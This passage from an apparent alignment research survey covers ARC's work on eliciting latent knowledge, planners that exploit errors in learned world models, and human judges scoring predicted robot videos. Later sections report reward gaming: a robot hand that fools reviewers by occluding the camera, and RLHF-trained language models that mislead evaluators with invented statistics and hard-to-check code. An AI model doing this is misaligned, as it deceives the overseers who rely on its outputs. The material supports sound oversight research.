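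*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) addresses the translation problem directly, with a method for describing a language model's internal activity in ordinary text without examples labelled by people. An autoencoder compresses something and then tries to rebuild the original from the compressed version. Here the description is the compressed version, so it scores well if it helps to reconstruct the activity. The method is close to the popular prize idea of rewarding answers that help another AI guess the predictor's internal state, and ARC's objection about hidden codes applies to it in principle.

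### Where ARC's work stands in 2026

ARC now spends most of its effort on a more basic problem. A visitor reported in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that the original idea made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current models, and that ARC had reorganised its work around a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. The conjecture is that one can estimate the average behaviour of a typical network of a given design at least as efficiently by analysing how it works as by running it on many random inputs.

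*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), by Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses an example from arithmetic to show how sampling differs from the kind of estimate ARC wants. Give each number below $2^{30}$ (about a billion) a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Suppose that someone checks 100 numbers and finds that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.2, because it assumes that the other numbers resemble these. ARC's preferred estimate assumes by default that the scores cancel out and corrects only for the 100 numbers checked, which gives 20 divided by about a billion. If this turns out to be badly wrong, ARC expects that some structure in the numbers explains why, and that a better estimate could take it into account. This matters for safety because a network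 that behaves well only when someone checks it would mislead anyone who relies on sampling.

ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a powerful model would do something catastrophic, and to train the model to lower that estimate. Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. He writes that nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". He also discusses a problem that some of the prize entries failed to solve, that a network's finished weights could be scrambled so thoroughly that inspecting them reveals nothing. ARC's answer is to watch the network throughout training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

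Current work is on a much smaller scale. ARC has a method that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights, and has launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on it. ARC can't yet fully explain even the small trained networks in its own test collection, one of which has only 432 parameters.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who came back to ARC as executive director in 2026, says he thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He is cautious about the alternatives too, and said in a November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people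 control a superintelligence.

Even if this plan succeeded, part of the SmartVault problem would remain unsolved. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests estimating how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model would also fool the investigators. To cover that case, he wants to define the diamond as whatever causes the usual pattern of observations. He calls his ideas about why this should work "far from a complete story".

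## Simulations of search against a learned predictor

The planners in ARC's counterexamples are hypothetical. Roboticists run much simpler planners in simulation, where they can carry out every plan and compare the result with the prediction. In most of these experiments, the planner searches for actions whose predicted result resembles a picture of the goal, and no person judges the predictions. If the search still finds plans whose predicted results match the goal but whose actual results don't, human misjudgment can't be the cause.

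### How the planner searches

Most of the predictors in these experiments output an embedding of each future frame instead of the frame itself. A plan's *predicted cost* is the distance from the last predicted embedding to the goal picture's embedding, so lower is better. Its *true cost* is the distance to the goal picture's embedding from the embedding of the frame the simulator reaches when it carries out the plan.

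The usual planner is the cross-entropy method (CEM). Tian and colleagues tested a version that works like this:

1. Draw 300 random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Forecast the result of each sequence and calculate its predicted cost.
3. Keep the 30 cheapest sequences and fit a new distribution to them.
4. Repeat for 30 rounds, then return the centre of the last distribution as the plan.

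Choosing one plan therefore takes 9,000 forecasts. The planner in the invented forgery example drew its plans independently, but CEM samples near the plans that scored best in earlier rounds, including any that scored well because the predictor was wrong about them.

### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian and colleagues carried out CEM's current plan after every round, not just the last. They used a published predictor called DINO-WM on a task called Wall, in which an agent has to get through a door to reach a goal. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and to 28% when they extended the search to 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In one example, the plan after 10 rounds reached the goal, but the plan after 30 rounds left the agent on the wrong side of the wall, although the predictor forecast that it would reach the goal.

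To separate this damage from problems that the planner never solved, they define an *adversarial rate* as the share of problems solved after at least one round on which the final plan fails. With CEM on Wall, the search solved 122 problems at some point, but the final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%. They could compare the working and failing plans directly on 61 Wall problems, and the predictor rated the failing plan as better every time.

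They repeated the test for 13 combinations of predictor, task and planner. Some used model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages the candidate plans, giving more weight to those with better scores. The last column of the table shows the success rate with a repair called the round-trip check.

| Predictor | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Final success | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
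| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
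| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

Six of the 13 lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved, and two lost none. DINO-WM appears at both ends of the table with the same planner, so whether a long search does harm depends on whether the predictor has errors that the search can reach.

Tian and colleagues found an error in the published training data for Wall. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the video frames but only one in the stored position records. The predictor learned both rates, and its forecasts underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent's position. Its error on held-out data looked normal, so the usual check missed the problem. CEM exploited the mistake with oversized actions. After the researchers corrected the records and trained the predictor further,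 the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and the success rate rose to 82%. The most dramatic result in the table is therefore due in large part to a mistake in one dataset, and other predictors may not have such a large error to exploit.

Limiting each action to the range in the training data lowered the adversarial rate on Wall only to 37%. It had no effect on the rate on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, because the bad plans there combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the predictor misjudges.

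Robots usually replan as they go, which hides some of this. The standard procedure on Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, lets the agent plan again, and succeeds 88% of the time. The SmartVault's planner chooses all its actions at once, so it would not be able to replan.

Other planners show weaker forms of the same effect. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, studied one that repeatedly adjusts its actions in whatever direction lowers the predicted distance to the target. In a simulated maze, the real distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 adjustments and stood at 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, so the later adjustments mostly made the prediction more optimistic. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, varied how much effort a small planner spent on a single decision in eight scenes. In one scene, more effort improved the plan's score but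 turned success into failure. In the other seven, it didn't change the outcome. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that several kinds of planner overestimated their returns by similar amounts. It found no evidence that its main gradient-based planner exploited the predictor more than random sampling did.

### Why the search selects errors

Write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as its true cost plus an error:

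$$c(a) = c_{\text{true}}(a) + e(a).$$

Let $\hat a$ be the plan with the lowest predicted cost and $a^*$ the one with the lowest true cost. Since $c(\hat a) \le c(a^*)$,

$$c_{\text{true}}(\hat a) - c_{\text{true}}(a^*) \;\le\; e(a^*) - e(\hat a).$$

An error that is the same for every plan cancels out. What hurts the planner is a predictor that flatters some plans more than others. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, prove that for $N$ fixed candidates, the expected loss is at most

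$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\log N},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the errors vary between plans. They assume that the errors average zero and have nothing to do with the true costs. Under this formula, going from 300 candidates to 9,000 raises the limit by only about a quarter.

But each round of CEM moves the candidates toward those with the lowest predicted costs in the round before. Tian and colleagues measured the effect on Wall by carrying out 50 candidates from a single round. At round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20 only 44% did, so the planner was by then selecting mostly for prediction error.

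Jia and colleagues also deliberately degraded a predictor by storing its numbers at lower precision, while keeping the task and the planner fixed. They then measured how often, when the planner failed, the predictor had rated CEM's failing choice at least as highly as a known solution. With DINO-WM on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, this happened in 22% of failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the predictor's errors cause the overrating.

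On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the original predictors already had this problem. When Jia and colleagues calculated the distance to the goal picture from the frame the arm actually reached, it ranked a successful plan above a failed one 94% of the time, but only 54% of the time when they used the predicted frame. Guessing would give 50%. A search four times as large lowered the predicted distance on 108 of 112 tasks, but the number of tasks solved went from 45 to 43. With a second predictor, the number solved rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

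### Forecasts that look like ordinary successes

Tian and colleagues tried several scores that an owner might use to catch adversarial plans by looking for oddities in the prediction alone. They measured how often each score ranks a working plan above a failing one, among problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round. Guessing again gives 50%.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 51% | 55% |
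| Distance from the nearest training frame | 47% | 46% |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 56% | 63% |

The novelty scores fail because the predicted endings are usually as close to the training data as real frames are. This was true for all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall and for 95% of those on Cube. Scores based on the actions did slightly better on Wall, at up to 63%, because some of the plans' actions were unusually large.

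CEM keeps candidates with low scores and discards the rest. This is enough to produce a false forecast that resembles an ordinary success, even though CEM has no representation of a reviewer and nothing that could count as an intention to fool one. This is the part of Christiano's argument that these experiments support most directly.

They also show why a predictor that does well on ordinary plans may do worse on plans found by search. Liu and colleagues had one predictor rank sets of eight plans, and carried all of them out from the same starting point. The predictor picked the best of the eight 27% of the time when the plans were recorded action sequences, but only 12% of the time when they came from a long search. Guessing would have picked the best 12.5% of the time. The predictor also underestimated the remaining distance to the target by an average of 17.4 for the searched plans and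 1.9 for the recorded ones. The searched plans it picked still ended closer to the target, because the recorded ones had not been made with that target in mind. Plans from a network that had learned to propose actions for a given goal ended slightly closer still, and the predictor barely underestimated their remaining distance.

### Reading the actions back

A plan's forecast can be checked against the plan's list of actions, a test that has no equivalent for a doctored image. If the plan includes a large movement and the forecast shows a small one, something is wrong with the forecast, even if it looks realistic. Tian and colleagues build this test into the search with their *round-trip check*.

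They train a small network $g$ to look at two consecutive embeddings, $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$, and work out which actions led from one to the other. Their predictors forecast one embedding for every five actions, so the network can't recover each action. An agent that steps left and then right ends up in the same place as one that steps right and then left. On tasks such as Wall, though, the two embeddings do determine the sum of the five actions, $s(a_t)$. For a plan with $H$ such blocks, the mismatch is

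$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \big\rVert^2,$$

where the hats mark predicted embeddings. The planner then minimises $c(a) + \lambda r(a)$, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much a mismatch counts.

The check doesn't have to decide whether any particular plan is adversarial. It only has to change the order of the candidates within one search. A working plan beats an adversarial one when

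$$\lambda\,\big[r(a_{\text{adv}}) - r(a_{\text{work}})\big] \;>\; c(a_{\text{work}}) - c(a_{\text{adv}}),$$

that is, when the penalty for the extra mismatch outweighs the predictor's mistaken preference.

In the Wall environment with CEM search, the check raised the success rate from 39% to 76% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%, while adding 0.2% to planning time. Stopping the search at its best round instead gave a success rate of only 56%. The check achieved its gains without anyone correcting the faulty position records.

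The check helped much less on Reacher, where the actions are torques on a robot's joints and their effects don't simply add up. It brought no significant gain for any of the six planners with low adversarial rates, and most of them succeeded less often with it. Tian and colleagues recommend using the check only on planners with high adversarial rates. Estimating a planner's rate takes about 50 trial problems. An owner can do this in a simulator, but it means carrying out plans that may fail.

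Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Illusion*, apply a similar idea to models that generate a video and the matching robot actions together. In one forecast, a banana stays beside the gripper, but in the actual run the gripper knocks it away. Choosing among four candidates by how well the video agrees with the actions raised success from 6% to 16% (3 to 8 of 50 attempts) on 10 simulated tasks. Adding scores for smooth movement and predicted progress raised it to 24%. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a video can agree with its actions and still be wrong about what will happen. For example, the arm could move exactly as predicted while the banana slips.

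### Good videos and good decisions

A predictor that makes better videos might also make a planner safer. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* tests this with a predictor that generates actual frames. It measures decisions by regret, scaled so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1.

In a simulated task where a robot pushes a block toward a target, the 22% of decisions whose videos matched the real frames most closely were worse on average than the rest, with a regret of 0.49 compared with 0.26. Among decisions by any one trained model, though, picture quality had almost no relation to regret. The standard model also made more realistic videos overall than the version adjusted for planning, but its regret was 3.1 times as high. In one example, a sharp video shows the arm reaching its target when it really misses. In another, the arm is blurred but ends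 up in the right place, which is enough for planning.

These quality measures are automatic, and people who score generated videos may respond to other things. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, likewise got uneven gains when they chose robot actions by the visual quality, physical consistency or apparent progress of the predicted outcome.

*Plausible Videos* locates the trouble in actions that the training data rarely contain. Let $\pi$ be the planner and $\pi_b$ the behaviour that the training videos recorded. The weight $\alpha_\pi(x,a) = \pi(a \mid x)/\pi_b(a \mid x)$ compares how often each of them takes action $a$ in scene $x$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical error in the predicted utility $\hat u$ on the training data, ignoring any error that all actions share. If $\pi^*$ always takes the best action $a^*$, then

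$$\text{Regret}(\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\lVert \alpha_{\pi^*} - \alpha_\pi \rVert + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat u(x,a^*) - \hat u_\pi(x)\big].$$

The planner can lose a lot if the predictor is inaccurate and the planner differs from the best planner on actions that the recordings hardly cover. The last term is the predicted utility that the planner gives up by not taking $a^*$. It is never positive for a planner that always takes the action with the highest predicted utility.

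Coverage strongly affects how much regret a given $\varepsilon$ allows. In an invented example with two actions, the planner wrongly takes the one that makes up a share $p$ of the recordings, and the distance between the weights is $\sqrt{1/p + 1/(1-p)}$. This distance is 2.3 if the action appears in a quarter of the recordings and 14.2 if it appears in one of 200, so the same $\varepsilon$ allows about six times as much regret in the second case.

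Nobody knows $a^*$ in advance, so the researchers turn the bound into a *certificate* that compares the planner with each fixed action $b$:

$$\text{Cert}_b = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat u_\pi(x) - \hat u(x,b)\big] - \hat\varepsilon\,\lVert \hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi \rVert.$$

This is the planner's predicted advantage over $b$, minus an allowance for error and thin coverage. The researchers trust the planner if the result stays above a small negative tolerance for every $b$. They also calculate a version for single decisions, which compares the choice only with actions that the recordings cover well enough. In the block-pushing task, the decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. The certificate was conservative, passing only 22% of decisions.

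More search also helped in this task when the recordings included enough departures from the robot's default action. When 5% of the recordings departed from it, considering 128 candidate actions instead of 16 cut the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. When only 0.5% did, regret stayed at about 0.75 however many candidates the planner considered, but new recordings of the missing actions helped.

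### What a better predictor would fix

Correcting the predictor nearly eliminated the adversarial plans on Wall. An adversarial plan depends on a false forecast, so a perfect predictor would leave none, but planning could still be unreliable. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned predictor with the simulator's true dynamics and found that planning barely improved, because the search kept missing good plans. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three predictors and changed only how CEM draws its candidates. Failures fell from 135 to 61 over 1,188 attempts, so at least 55% of the original failures were not due to the predictors.

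Jia and colleagues report that CEM's failures on Wall come mostly from missed plans. In 19 of 25 failures, the predictor scored a scripted route through the door higher than the plan CEM returned. This is compatible with the results of Tian and colleagues, who compared the final plan with an earlier plan from the same search. A final plan can score higher than the working plan it replaced and still score lower than a route the search never tried.

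A perfect predictor would not correct the reward model either. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) gave a planner the true simulator as its predictor and a reward model trained on one person's comparisons of 300 pairs of clips. The task was to open a drawer. The reward model agreed with 97% of held-out comparisons. A policy that imitated demonstrations opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs, and a gentle search that started from this policy did so in 20 of 20. When the planner searched harder, it opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs, and in a recorded run the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. A hard search with the true reward succeeded every time. Here too, the damage depends on the task, since harder search helped the same kind of planner open a window.

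None of these experiments tests sensor tampering or staged scenes, which are a different problem because the forecast is correct. A plan that puts a glass diamond on the pedestal has a low true cost as well as a low predicted one. It also passes the round-trip check, because the arm that places the copy moves exactly as the forecast shows. A more accurate predictor would remove the adversarial plans from the planner's options, but it would leave this one and forecast its appearance more reliably.

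## Experiments with human judges

People score the SmartVault's planner, whereas a distance calculation scored most of the planners in those simulations. It therefore matters how often people approve a bad result, and how much that rate rises after a system is trained to win their approval.

Researchers have studied how often people are wrong when nothing is exploiting their weaknesses, and how much exploitation adds to their errors, but mostly in separate experiments. Robotics studies give a rough idea of the baseline error rate by asking people to score predicted videos of robots that nobody trained to please the scorers. Language-model studies give a rough idea of the added error by asking people to check answers from models before and after training on an imitation of human approval.

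The studies report two measures that are easy to mix up. The *false approval rate* is the share of failures that reviewers approve. The *bias* is the success rate that reviewers see in the predictions minus the real success rate. Reviewers can have no bias and still approve many failures if they reject an equal number of successes.

### Early work on imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) built something close to the SmartVault's training loop in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their method, ReQueST, searches inside a learned predictor for hypothetical behaviours and has a reviewer score each one. Some are behaviours the reward model currently rates highly, so the reviewer can correct its overestimates before the agent acts on them. They tested the method on a simple navigation task and a car-racing game, using simulated users instead of people.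 The simulated users scored by the true reward function, so the tests left out the human error at issue here.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used human contractors to supply both the recordings that trained the predictor and the feedback that trained the reward model. The resulting agent collected objects in a first-person 3D world and behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning. So people's ratings of predicted video can train an agent that behaves well, at least in a small world where most of what matters is probably visible. Both papers evaluated the method mainly by the agent's behavior, which is weak evidence of how accurately people read the predictions.

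### Scoring predicted videos of robots

Roboticists now use predicted video because real trials are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a robot policy that took 100 hours of human work to test over 2,500 runs. If people could score predicted runs instead, developers could compare policies without running them on a robot.

Google DeepMind had people judge simulated robot runs generated by a version of its video generator Veo 2 that it had trained further on robot recordings (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*). The predictor takes the current picture and the robot's next planned poses, and generates the frames that four cameras would record. The policy chooses its next movements from those frames, so the whole run takes place inside the predictor. People marked each eight-second run as a success or a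 failure. They scored eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The whole project included more than 1,600 real trials for comparison.

The predicted success rates ranked the eight policies accurately and correlated strongly and linearly with the real ones, but they were too low. The researchers also edited the scenes and then rebuilt the edited versions in the laboratory. For the best policy, the predictions correctly showed that extra objects on the table would reduce success the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to handle the most. The correlation with real success was 0.86, and the predicted rates were again too low.

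To score the rankings, Choromanski and colleagues use a measure called mean maximum rank violation. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{the predictions put } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}].$$

A perfect ranking scores 0, and the edited scenes scored 0.06. Neither this measure nor a correlation would detect a predictor that halved every success rate. Real rates of 80%, 60% and 40% would become 40%, 30% and 20%, but the order would be the same and the correlation would be exactly 1. These predictions would be good enough for choosing the best of three policies, but an owner deciding whether a particular plan is good enough also needs the predicted rate to be close to the real one.

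The predictions also helped people find dangerous behaviour. In one predicted video, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop while scissors were still on it. When the researchers set up both scenes with props, the real robot did the same things. A reviewer could recognise the harm because it happened in front of the camera.

### Mistakes about single runs

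Li and colleagues report counts for individual runs in their tests of DreamTrue. Four policies carried out 240 runs of three two-armed tasks in a simulator, and 144 of the runs failed. DreamTrue and an earlier predictor, Ctrl-World, each generated a video from every run's full list of actions. Reviewers who didn't know which predictor or policy they were watching decided by majority whether each task had succeeded.

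| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that reviewers scored as successes | 26 of 144 (18%) | 12 of 144 (8%) |
| Successes that reviewers scored as failures | 13 of 96 (14%) | 11 of 96 (11%) |
| Share of apparent successes that were failures | 24% | 12% |
| Bias in the success rate | +5.42 points | +0.42 points |
| Average error in the success rate, over 24 combinations of task, policy and setting | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |

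DreamTrue had almost no bias, but 23 of its 240 verdicts were wrong. The false approvals and the wrongly rejected successes nearly cancelled out.

Ctrl-World overestimated the success of bad policies in particular, because its videos often showed a task being completed after a failed grasp. According to the line Li and colleagues fitted to its results, a policy that always failed would appear to succeed about 9% of the time, while one that always succeeded would get roughly the right score.

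These numbers also depend on how often the robot really succeeds, which was 40% of the time. If only 5% of runs had succeeded and reviewers had made mistakes at the same rates, about 80% of the apparent successes would have been failures with Ctrl-World, and 64% with DreamTrue. So when a task is hard, a reviewer with a fairly low false approval rate can still be wrong about most of the plans they approve.

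It isn't clear how many of these mistakes were the reviewers' own. Like the judges in *World Models Dream of Success*, some may have correctly read a video that was wrong. Reviewers also agree fairly well about what they see. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, three people checked 960 predicted videos for visible defects, and any two of them agreed about 90% of the time on whether a video had one.

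### Predictors that are too pessimistic

In *PiL-World*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) had the same kind of reviewer score both real and predicted runs. They tested a policy on 154 short tasks with a real two-armed robot, then had it attempt each task inside a predictor, starting from the same picture and instruction. Three people labelled every run. A reviewer who is too generous about what counts as a stable stack will probably be generous to both versions, so the difference between the two success rates should come mostly from the predictor.

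| Task | Real success | Success in Ctrl-World | Success in PiL-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort cubes by size | 83.3% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| Stack bowls | 96.7% | 24.1% | 92.5% |
| Stack blocks | 50.0% | 4.9% | 33.3% |

Both predictors made the policy look worse than it was. The average gap was 63.2 points for Ctrl-World and 12.0 points for PiL-World.

Ctrl-World was slightly too optimistic in one laboratory's test and extremely pessimistic in another's, most likely because the two laboratories ran it differently. Li and colleagues gave it the complete list of actions from a finished run, so a bad frame couldn't change what the robot did next. In the other test, the policy had to act on the frames that Ctrl-World generated, so a distorted frame could lead to a bad movement, which could lead to an even stranger frame. The reviewers also marked where each video first went obviously wrong, for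 example because an object vanished or an arm jumped. On average, this happened 41.5% of the way through Ctrl-World's videos and 70.1% of the way through PiL-World's. Such errors can lower the predicted success rate, because reviewers won't mark a stacking task as a success once the bowl has disappeared.

But acting on predicted frames doesn't always produce pessimism. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) also let policies react to the predictor's own frames and found that "hallucinated success" was the most common error of predictors trained on human-collected data. The likely cause is again a shortage of failed attempts in the training data.

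To fix this, they let a robot play with objects unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time, including overnight, and trained a new predictor on the resulting 30 hours of clumsy play. They tested it on 18 policies, with 20 real runs and 50 predicted runs of each. The predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.88. Some of the disagreement is probably chance, since the standard error over 20 runs is about 11 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time.

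The direction of the bias in predicted video therefore varies with the training data, the policy, and whether the policy has to respond to the predictor's frames, so reviewers can't learn a fixed correction for it.

### Realistic videos with the wrong ending

*GigaWorld-1* used a scoring scale that separates how a video looks from whether it ends correctly. Its videos came from more than 100 teams in a public competition. The researchers joined 324,000 short predicted segments into complete runs of about 20 to 30 segments each, and three people scored each run against the real one:

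| Score | Same outcome as the real run? | Quality of the video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Good |
| 2 | Yes | Visibly flawed |
| 1 | No | Good |
| 0 | No | Broken |

The researchers found that a predictor's usefulness depended mainly on whether it followed the robot's actions faithfully over a long run, and less on how realistic its video looked over a few seconds, so a realistic video with the wrong ending scores lower than an ugly one with the right ending.

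These annotators could compare each prediction with what had really happened, but the SmartVault's reviewer can't. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for checking robots, that scoring a predicted run means judging both whether the policy succeeded in the video and whether the video is right about what would have happened. Without a real run, the reviewer must make the second judgment from their own understanding of the scene. This is fairly easy for an eight-second video of a familiar object on a table, but it would not be for a long plan full of unfamiliar machinery.

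### Nobody trained these robots to please the reviewers

The policies in the Veo, DreamTrue and PiL-World tests learned to do tasks, largely by imitating demonstrations. Reviewers scored them afterwards, so the scores didn't affect how the policies behaved. Policies failed by dropping something or reaching for the wrong object, and their training didn't reward failures that looked like success. The reviewers' false approval rates are therefore a starting point for estimating how often they might wrongly approve policies optimized to win their approval.

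*PlayWorld* went further and trained policies inside the predictor. The policies were scored not by a person but by a small network that had learned from demonstrations to estimate progress on a task. With the predictor trained on 30 hours of play, this raised real success rates by up to 65%. With a predictor trained on demonstrations, the policy began to exploit the predictor's errors and its real success rate fell. Yin and colleagues also saw policies get worse in reality after long training while they still seemed to be improving inside the predictor. Some policies that had learned nonsensical movements this way still worked on the real robot. The researchers suspect that the situations in which those movements scored well never came up in reality.

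DreamTrue is unusual because its developers trained the predictor itself to satisfy reviewers. People marked visible defects in tens of thousands of videos, a reward model learned to imitate their judgments, and the developers then trained the predictor further to produce videos that the reward model would pass. The finished predictor led reviewers into fewer false approvals than Ctrl-World did, although this training might be expected to produce videos that hide their mistakes well. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, since the two predictors differ in many other ways. Li and colleagues also warn that when something blocks the view, their method may reward interactions that look plausible but are physically wrong.

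According to Wan and colleagues, developers already use automatic scorers to rank a robot's possible actions and to supply rewards in training, and human verdicts often provide the data for those scorers. As this becomes more common, more robots will be selected for behavior that people approve of.

### The robot hand

In 2017, a robot trained by OpenAI learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. This is a simple example of training that reinforces a trick because people approve of the result. People compared clips of the robot, and their choices were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train the robot's policy. The trick required no knowledge of cameras, because some of the positions the robot tried happened to line up with the object on the screen, and reviewers who couldn't judge depth preferred them.

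OpenAI reported this as an example and gave no rate of false approvals. The reviewers were judging recordings of what the robot had already done, so a bad predictor can't have been the cause. OpenAI solved the problem by adding depth cues to the scene, which suggests that the reviewers had been attentive enough but lacked the information they needed.

### Reviewers of language models

Behavior that exploits a reward model doesn't necessarily fool people. In one well-known case, an agent steering a boat in a racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly for points, and anyone watching could tell that it wasn't racing. Similarly, in the drawer experiment described earlier, the reward model gave a high score to a video of an arm pulling at the air, which a person might have rejected at once.

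Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model trained against an imitation of human judgment would also fool real humans. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

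The models were small even then, with about seven billion parameters each. The researchers first trained each model to imitate good examples, then trained it to earn a high score. For the reading task, they tried one score learned from people's ratings of similar arguments and another learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they watched how their reviewers worked. The reviewers typically wrote and ran two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave the model full marks if its program passed the two simplest of the available tests, which numbered 34 on average.

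This crude score correlated with the reviewers' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The verdicts correlated less strongly with actual correctness (0.49). Training a model on this score therefore taught it to get people's approval more than to be correct.

For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts. They saw each question only once and didn't know whether the answer came from a model before or after training.

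| Task and training score | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that reviewers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

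Approval went up, but the models barely got better at the tasks. This is close to deceptive inflation as defined earlier, since the trained models both looked better and were more overrated. The last column includes only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increase. With two possible answers, a reviewer who tossed a coin would approve half of the wrong ones, but the reviewers of both trained reading models approved more than half.

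The trained reading model invented authoritative-sounding statistics and picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. The untrained model also invented evidence, but often the evidence was irrelevant, or the argument switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other.

The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so reviewers relied more on their own tests. Its wrong programs often passed all of these tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and the reviewer found its mistake easily because the code was neatly organised.

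Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. Reviewers put no less effort into the trained models' answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading task either way, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of reviewers, depending on the setting, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people. When the researchers trained models on real correctness, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong answers fooled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed score caused the effect.

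### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this result in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* They reviewed the code and argue that much of the result may be due to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the three settings, ran it again, and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. Wen has defended the setup as realistic.

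The bugs don't change the finding that the 45 reviewers approved more wrong answers after the model's training than before it. The critique does undermine the explanation for that finding, and especially the claim that a developer following ordinary practice would get the same result. A setup that is very easy to exploit might fairly imitate a powerful search against a weak score, but that depends on the bug. For example, if a bug stopped the model from learning the task properly, persuasion may have been the only way left for it to improve. Chandna and colleagues reran only one setting, so the other two results haven't been retested.

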